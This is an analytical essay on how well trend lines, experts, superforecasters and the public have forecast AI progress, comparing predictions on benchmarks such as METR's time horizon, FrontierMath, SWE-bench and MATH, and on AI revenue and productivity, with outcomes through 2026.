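Even a perfect measure of these tasks would leave out work that no program can check. With TH2, METR added some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier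 every model had been clearly below it. But a handful of such tasks and two dates are too few to estimate a growth rate, so judgment tasks don't yet have a trend line to test.

The internal figures from OpenAI and Google that Naam compiled show a similar gap for everyday work. The successful forecasts in the table above are therefore about checkable software work, and they don't support predictions about progress in research as a whole without further argument.

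### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures.

One measure was METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. The other three were indexes that estimate a model's ability from its results on questions of varying difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks and goes back to March 2022. A mathematics index pools several tests, from competition problems to FrontierMath. The last index comes from WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

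The simplest curve was a straight line. Two others allowed one change of slope. One fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to all other models. The other used an algorithm to determine whether and when the slope changed. The remaining five curved upward: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because the METR data were already logarithms, an exponential fitted to them means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

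Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored it on later data, then added one more observation and repeated. The earliest cutoffs were January 2024 for METR's measure, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated the typical error (the root mean square) for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. It had chosen in advance to use the six-month window as the main test.

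The separate lines for reasoning and other models were the most accurate overall on METR's measure, the ECI and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the single straight line was the most accurate and progress showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

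These conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, for example by including all the main releases from three leading companies instead of only the record-setting models. Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve ranked first.

The ranking benefits from hindsight, though. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. At the earliest cutoffs for METR's measure or the ECI, nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, and few would have thought to include one among the candidates. The winning method is a good way to forecast once a break has happened and someone has recognised it. A forecaster who did not know what had changed could still have used the algorithm that looks for a bend, or one of the upward curves. Epoch AI is unsure what caused the break, since companies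 also began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

The 12-month test is also easier than it sounds because it averages over every observation *within* 12 months of the cutoff. If releases are evenly spaced, the average forecast is only about six months ahead, and in the main six-month test it is about three. Epoch AI shows the errors in an interactive chart, but its written findings cover which curve ranked first, not how quickly the errors grow. The test uses many cutoffs, but the periods that follow them overlap. Even for the measure with the earliest cutoff, only two separate 12-month periods fit between January 2024 and April 2026.

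Newer data may already depart from Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the ECI to estimate that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. These figures come from Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and one company's models may not follow the same trend as the industry's best. If the estimate is right, however, a forecaster who had learned from 2024 and fitted a new line to reasoning models would have been too cautious again about a year later.

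### Earlier tests on benchmark scores

Some older back-tests used training compute instead of dates. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted benchmark scores against training compute and then predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

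Averaging helps because unexpectedly good results on some tasks offset unexpectedly bad results on others. If the errors on the 23 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce the error from 18 points to about 4. The actual figure of 6 suggests that the tasks share some of the error, which averaging cannot remove. A trend in a broad index is therefore more reliable than a trend in a single skill, and forecasts that AI will be able to do one particular thing by a given date call for extra caution.

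Training compute is growing four- to sixfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 15 to 20 months. Owen's test is easier than a real forecast that far ahead because it takes the new model's compute as known. Someone forecasting by date would also have to predict how much compute companies will use and whether they will find ways to get more from it.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and three colleagues back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They then extended the trend in models' ratings from head-to-head comparisons and converted the forecast ratings into benchmark scores. In February 2025 they predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that models with only basic tools and little tuning would solve 54%.

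The best result at the end of 2025 was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the main forecast was 6 points too high. The best score at the time of the forecast was about 65%, so the no-change rule would have been 16 points too low. That gives the forecast a skill of about 0.6. The other prediction did worse. With a minimal set of tools, Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems, 20 points more than predicted. Specialised software around the model mattered much less by then, which would have been hard to predict from a trend based on earlier models.

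Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models, but their forecasts for the best agents turned out too high. One reason could be that faulty or nearly impossible problems caused scores to level off, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80%, within a point of Opus 4.5.

### How far ahead the tests reach

The longest of these tests is a 21-month forecast, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the models of November 2026, and it has only one starting point. Pimpale and colleagues forecast about 11 months ahead, and Epoch AI's longest test covers a year. The evidence is strongest for forecasts a few months ahead, where the choice of curve matters least. In METR's case, most of the error at a year or more came from using the wrong slope.

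Saturation also makes it hard to test forecasts over longer periods, and benchmarks saturate sooner when AI improves faster. Grading a five-year trend forecast today requires a measure that existed in 2021 and still distinguishes between the best models in 2026. MMLU came out in 2020 and was close to saturation by 2024. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, and the leading models were a point apart at the end of 2025. METR's measure covers a much wider range of ability, but METR had to replace or add tasks twice in 20 months to keep up.

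## Tournaments of 2019 to 2022 scored against simple rules

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an especially useful test of human judgment because its organisers used the same questions to score experts, superforecasters, the no-change rule and a rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. But the questions ranged from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons, so the rules could have done well overall without forecasting AI better than people did.

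### Who took part and what they forecast

The XPT had 169 participants. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the accuracy results in September 2025, it counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. An earlier series of its posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, and the accuracy comparison includes their forecasts only on questions in their own fields.

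The organisers promised questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty or more years ahead in their call for volunteers, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*. The 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 were all short-range.

Participants had four months to discuss and revise their forecasts, in four stages. They also wrote detailed explanations, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on the largest disagreements.

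News had a clearer effect. One question concerned the best AI score on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, barely above Minerva's score. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) explains that the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva and may have run out of time to account for it. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

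Steinhardt also reports that the benchmark questions were about 2024 and 2030, but the institute's announcement gives June 2025 as the date for those it scored. Either way, the scored AI forecasts had horizons of about two or three years.

### Why the simple rules were hard to beat

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

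Combining forecasts affected accuracy more than the choice between superforecasters and experts did. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. But with only 38 questions, this doesn't show that the trend rule was better than the medians.

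The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the kinds of question in the tournament. Some were about slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Others were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that predicts no change is almost impossible to beat on those.

Suppose a tournament has ten questions about unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every time will lose to a rule that always says 0%, unless at least one disaster happens. The chance that none happens is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the better forecaster will usually lose. Averaged over many such tournaments, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0196 per question, very slightly better than the rule's 0.02. A single tournament is too small to detect that difference, and it doesn't measure the main benefit of the 2% forecast, which is to warn people about disasters the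 rule treats as impossible.

The institute's summary compares people with the rules across all 38 questions combined. AI benchmark scores didn't move slowly and weren't rare events, so the summary's reasons for the rules' success don't apply to those scores.

### Too little change in AI, too much in clean energy

Both groups underestimated AI on all four outcomes the institute highlights. The figures for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages) are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one.

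| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities look worse than they are. When forecasts are well calibrated, the real score lands in the top quarter of the predicted range a quarter of the time, so a single figure of 25% is unremarkable. Low figures on all three benchmarks would be stronger evidence of poor forecasting if the errors were independent. A well-calibrated group would then have less than a 1% chance of three figures of 20.1% or less, so the superforecasters' results would be hard to put down to bad luck. The chance of three figures of 43.5% or less would be 8%, so the experts' results could be bad luck. But the same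 improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the errors weren't independent, and the three results may amount to little more than one surprise.

The Olympiad question is weaker evidence than its 2.3% suggests, because it asked forecasters to name a year and could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI progressed quickly. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' average probability from 9.7% to 12%, and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%.

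The experts' lead may also depend on very few people. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that only five to seven AI specialists answered some of the tournament's AI questions. In a group that small, one or two people can move the median a long way.

On clean energy, both groups made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million.

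In all these cases, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups' overall scores were nearly equal, but their relative accuracy may depend on the subject, and the experts might have scored higher in a tournament with more AI questions.

The clean-energy results also show that a no-change rule can beat experts. If carbon capture grew at all between 2022 and 2024, it started from less than 0.01 million tonnes, so predicting no change would have been off by less than 0.01 million tonnes, while the experts were off by 0.59 million. The experts presumably knew about planned plants and government subsidies, but this knowledge made their forecasts worse if it led them to expect plants that were not finished on time.

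### The rules on AI questions alone

The no-change rule would have done badly on MATH in the XPT. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If this was the question that the institute scored, the real result must have been between those two values, because the experts gave it a 21.4% chance. Their median would then have been at most 15 points too low, while predicting no change from Minerva's 50% would have been at least 30 points too low.

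The accuracy of a trend rule would have depended on whether the forecaster drew the line before or after Minerva. A line drawn before it would have been nearly flat at about 7%, a very pessimistic forecast. After Minerva, the odds of a correct answer had risen about fourteenfold in a year. Two more years at that rate would take the score above 99%, which is 5 to 20 points too high. That error could be slightly smaller or slightly larger than the error of the experts' median.

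An earlier contest lets us compare people with simple rules over one year. In August 2021, Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on the platform Hypermind of results on four benchmarks. The first forecasts were for June 30, 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
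| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, but the forecasters still did better than the no-change rule. Their skill relative to that rule was 0.13 on MATH, where the best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and 0.56 on MMLU, where the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the 2021 score as 44%.

The MATH result depended on timing, because Google released Minerva on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, so the no-change rule would have been almost exactly right and the forecasters about 6 points too high. People would then have remembered the forecasters as overestimating AI in mathematics. When benchmark scores move in large jumps, a one-year test reveals little about forecasting skill unless it covers many benchmarks.

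The forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but AI came close to the 2025 figure in less than one year instead of four. Their forecasts form nearly a straight line on the logistic scale, with the odds of a correct answer roughly doubling each year. In effect, they had drawn a trend line for a benchmark that had almost no history.

Stronger incentives might not have helped. The prizes averaged about $20 per participant per question, but Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026.

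In 2021 the MATH benchmark was only a few months old, so nobody could have calculated a useful trend over time. Its creators instead measured how accuracy improved with model size. They found that it improved very slowly and concluded that, if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. Their reasoning was sound, but a forecaster who extended the size trend would have been far too pessimistic. Besides making Minerva large, its developers trained it on a great deal of mathematical text and had it take a majority vote among several answers to each problem.

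By July 2022 there was enough history to apply a crude trend rule, which assumed that the odds of a correct answer would rise by the same factor as in the previous year. For June 2023, the rule gave 93% on MATH and 85% on MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%. The trend rule was much closer than the no-change rule on MMLU, missing by 2 points rather than 19, but slightly worse on MATH, where it was 24 points too high and the no-change rule was 19 points too low.

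The question's terms barred calculators, which explains part of the MATH error. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% by August 2023, much closer to the trend.

Some of the human forecasts were more consistently accurate. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information but gave a median of about 72.5% for MMLU, which was 14 points too low. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

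Steinhardt used overall trends, but he also listed specific improvements researchers might make to the best MATH system and estimated how many points each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of about 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. This kind of reasoning can help when the latest jump is a poor guide to the next one, as it was for MATH. But the evidence comes from two questions and one forecaster, who chose to publish his predictions.

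Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself above the XPT's AI experts, the experts above the superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He judged the XPT forecasts for 2024 against newer forecasts because the results weren't available yet. The results later supported his view that the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks.

At least one forecaster who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT knew GPT-4's MMLU result many months before OpenAI published it, and chose not to answer the MMLU question. Others with the same knowledge might have answered and improved their group's score.

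### Does accuracy fall as the forecast horizon lengthens?

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament covered a wider range of forecast horizons, from six months to more than six years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned it in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the crowd's combined forecast on each question when it closed.

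The scoring compares the crowd's forecast with a uniform forecast, in which every value in the question's allowed range is equally likely. A score of 0 means the two did equally well. On the base-2 scale that Prieto describes, a score of 1 means the crowd's forecast gave the true value twice the probability that the uniform forecast gave it. The crowd's average score was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the probability. Across all questions of this kind on Metaculus, the average was 2.17, or about 4.5 times.

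Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected that this comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which was unusual for the site. He also questioned the use of the finding that about 70% of the forecasts had beaten the even spread. A perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three, because the less likely sums sometimes come up.

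Prieto found no relationship between the score and the time from a question's closing to its answer, but the test was too weak to rule out the expected growth in errors over longer horizons. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score per unit of time ran from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, the score could have fallen by as much as 0.73 a year, enough to erase the crowd's average advantage over the even spread in about twelve months. The test mostly compared questions less than a year ahead with questions about two years ahead, because the longest ones were still open.

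The crowd's forecasts can also get further from the truth at longer horizons while its score stays the same. The score compares the crowd with a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the allowed range, and that forecast also gets worse if questions about the distant future have wider ranges. The even spread is also a much weaker baseline than either of the XPT's rules, because it ignores the current value. The Metaculus results therefore can't show whether the crowd would have beaten a trend line at any horizon.

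Across all the questions, the crowd was about as likely to be too high as too low. But it underestimated progress on benchmark scores and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of new research papers. Its economic forecasts, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

The overestimates on hardware are weak evidence about the resources going into AI. Some questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The largest errors were on the price of graphics processors, which rose after the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners increased demand. A trend line fitted to earlier prices would have missed this rise too. Prieto found that when the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th,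 so the crowd was also too confident.

Forecasts in an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, did much better. They scored an average of 1.77 on the 11 resolved numerical questions and showed no sign of bias. The participants were top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. The difference could be due to their skill, easier questions or chance.

In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought catastrophes were by 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to favor either the optimists' or the pessimists' long-range forecasts. It may still predict accuracy over five to eight years, which the institute can begin to check when the 2030 questions resolve.

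## Expert and superforecaster predictions for 2025 and 2026

Most of the forecasts in the tournaments of 2019 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, and many were about subjects other than AI. Two newer surveys consist almost entirely of AI questions. Enough of those questions have now been resolved to compare the forecasts with the trends forecasters could see at the time.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

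AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the results. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most were therefore neither senior experts nor superforecasters, though a few had strong forecasting records.

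| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
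| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The median forecasts were far more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. A trend rule is harder to apply because the benchmarks were so new. FrontierMath, for example, had been public for only a few weeks.

The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly because of its timing. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. If the overall median of 40% includes both groups, people who answered afterwards must have had a median of at least 40%. They were right not to predict another jump of the same size. Going from 2% to 24% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 15, and the same increase in odds over another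 year would have given 83%, twice the actual score.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and that companies were training their models for this one. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and finds the result slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty problems kept scores near 80%, because other analyses suggest that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved 87% of all the problems.

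The worst miss was on Cybench, partly because AI Digest had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, which was 20 points too low. It implied that the odds of success would triple from their level at 35%. Tripling the odds from 45% instead gives 71%, so the outdated score accounts for about 9 of the 20 points. Epoch AI suggests two other reasons, based on respondents' written explanations. Some people called the benchmark hard without extending any trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

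Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI raised all three, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. But AI Digest had said in 2025 that nobody could settle the weapons question, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question the score improves to 0.14. These forecasts are weak evidence either way, because the result depends so heavily on one disputed question.

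### LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores

The LEAP panel has better-known experts and pays them for accuracy as well as for taking part. The 339 experts described by Murphy and colleagues include 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

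At the time of the first survey, in mid-2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert predicted 75% for the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The public's median forecasts were 27% for 2025, 38% for 2027 and 50% for 2030. The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, already above the public's forecast for 2027. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of AI forecasts by a writer who was on the panel, reports a best score of 94% by September 2026. That score passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

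A trend line could have done much better, depending on its scale. The best score had risen 18 percentage points in a year, from about 1% in June 2024. A straight line through those scores reaches 28% at the end of 2025, almost the same as the public's forecast. A line fitted on the logistic scale reaches 53% at the end of 2025, which is 12 points too high, and 92% in September 2026, which is 2 points too low.

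The line is based on only two scores, so a few more correct answers in 2024 would have changed its slope. If the first score had been 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for September 2026 would have been 83%, still far above what the public expected for the end of 2027. Some panelists had reasoned similarly. One expected the jumps to grow as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. Others thought the fastest progress was already over.

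Todd writes that he did not fully appreciate at the time that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his own LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath were 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and describes himself as more bullish than most. He may have written 2026 by mistake, since LEAP's questions covered 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% would have been an ordinary forecast for 2026 even among the public. If he meant 2025, his forecast was about 9 points too low rather than more than 60.

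LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, were also too low, though it is less clear by how much. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

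These scores are closer than they look. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set contained only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so the scores could differ by just three problems. They might come from different models or from different quarters' problems. Either way, AI had reached the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks.

But a test this small can't show how fast AI was improving. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one of the 15 problems (7%). A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. When many models take the test, the one with the highest score will often have been lucky. A trend line rising from one solved problem to five would therefore be a poor guide to the next year, as would a flat one.

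Some of LEAP's questions were about single events, which have no past scores to extend. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected FrontierMath to saturate more slowly and thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. A better forecast of the benchmark would have corrected only the first of these errors.

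### The task time horizon in 2026

The forecasts in LEAP's spring 2026 survey can be compared directly with METR's trend lines. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% task time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

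With 255 days left in the year, a doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, gives 1.5 × 2^(255/213), or 3.4 hours. METR's 131-day estimate for models since 2023 gives 5.8 hours. The two expert groups may not have calculated either trend, but their forecasts almost exactly matched the slower one, even though METR had published the faster estimate three months earlier.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The 1.5-hour figure had more than doubled in 18 days, a rise that would have taken more than seven months on the slower trend and four and a half on the faster one. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so much of the jump had probably happened before METR measured it, and panelists who started from the published figure were starting too low.

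Starting from the new figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and the 131-day trend gives 10.9. The older starting value lowers the year-end forecast by a factor of 1.9, and the slower doubling time lowers it by a further factor of 1.6. Mythos may have been an unusually large step, in which case growth could slow for a while and these projections would be too high. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought the forecast was on track.

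Panelists' longer-range forecasts departed much further from the trend. Panelists also predicted when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach that length in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in March 2027 if it doubled every 131 days. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

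The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 is only 1.2 doublings in four years, or more than three years per doubling. The superforecasters' medians imply about 20 months per doubling. Some panelists may have expected AI to slow down, while others may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. The medians also come from two different questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. Even so, the panel's forecasts followed the slow trend for eight months and then fell well below it.

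In January, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the same year, deliberately above the long-run trend. By March this already seemed too low to her, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

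If November's figure of about 40 hours grew for six more weeks at METR's latest doubling time, it would reach 52 hours at the end of the year. By that estimate, Cotra's January forecast was about half the right value and her March forecast was about twice the right value. The comparison is rough because she was thinking of the older tasks, and AI might score higher on them. But the estimate that led her to revise her forecast was very uncertain, so a smaller revision would have been reasonable.

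### Revenue, use at work and productivity

The survey's largest miss for 2025 was AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents had seen a starting value of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI portion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

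The revenue history that AI Digest supplied with the question supported a higher forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. Extending that growth for another 16 months gives $18.4 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $0.1 billion in September 2023 and was projected to reach $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same growth rate gives $6.3 billion a year later. Adding xAI's $0.1 billion, unchanged, brings the total to about $25 billion. That is 18% too low, while the median forecast was 47% too low. Respondents may have put too much weight on OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion for 2025, which AI Digest also mentioned. That projection was for revenue over the whole year, and after a year of rapid growth, annualised revenue would be well above it.

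Revenue also grew faster than the trend in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. If revenue had kept growing at 2025's rate of 4.8 times a year, it would have been about $76 billion at the end of July. Todd's own year-end forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

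Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from 0.4% or 0.5% a year earlier, so the no-change rule was much more accurate.

Forecasts of AI use at work look slightly too low, but the starting value was again wrong. The LEAP experts' median forecasts, as quoted in the forecasting-market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, were 4% of US work hours for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd gives the 2025 result as 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that panelists had seen a 2% baseline for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The revised paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

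The experts had thus predicted that use would double in about a year. It rose by only 40% from the revised midpoint, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast of the level was too low. If they had predicted the same growth from the revised midpoint, their forecast would have been 8%, which is further from the actual level. The uncertainty in the baseline is also larger than the change they were predicting, so this result can hardly count for or against them.

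Forecasts for the whole economy have been more accurate, mainly because little has changed. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. Those forecasts were close to predicting no change. LEAP's experts did depart from one economic trend. They expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, while the recent trend implied 6.8%. That forecast can't be scored for another four years.

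Experts also got the direction of an effect wrong in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The economists' forecast was off by 58 percentage points, while a forecast of no effect would have been off by 19.

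METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger. The 24% time saving that developers originally forecast may have come later than they expected.

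In early 2025, forecasters had no series of productivity measurements to extrapolate. Coding benchmark scores were rising quickly, but the benchmarks measured whether a model could solve a self-contained problem, not whether it saved time for someone who already knew the code. Even a perfect forecast of the scores could have led to a wrong forecast of productivity.

### Which trend people followed

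Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rough correction, he suggests that what the leaders expect within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

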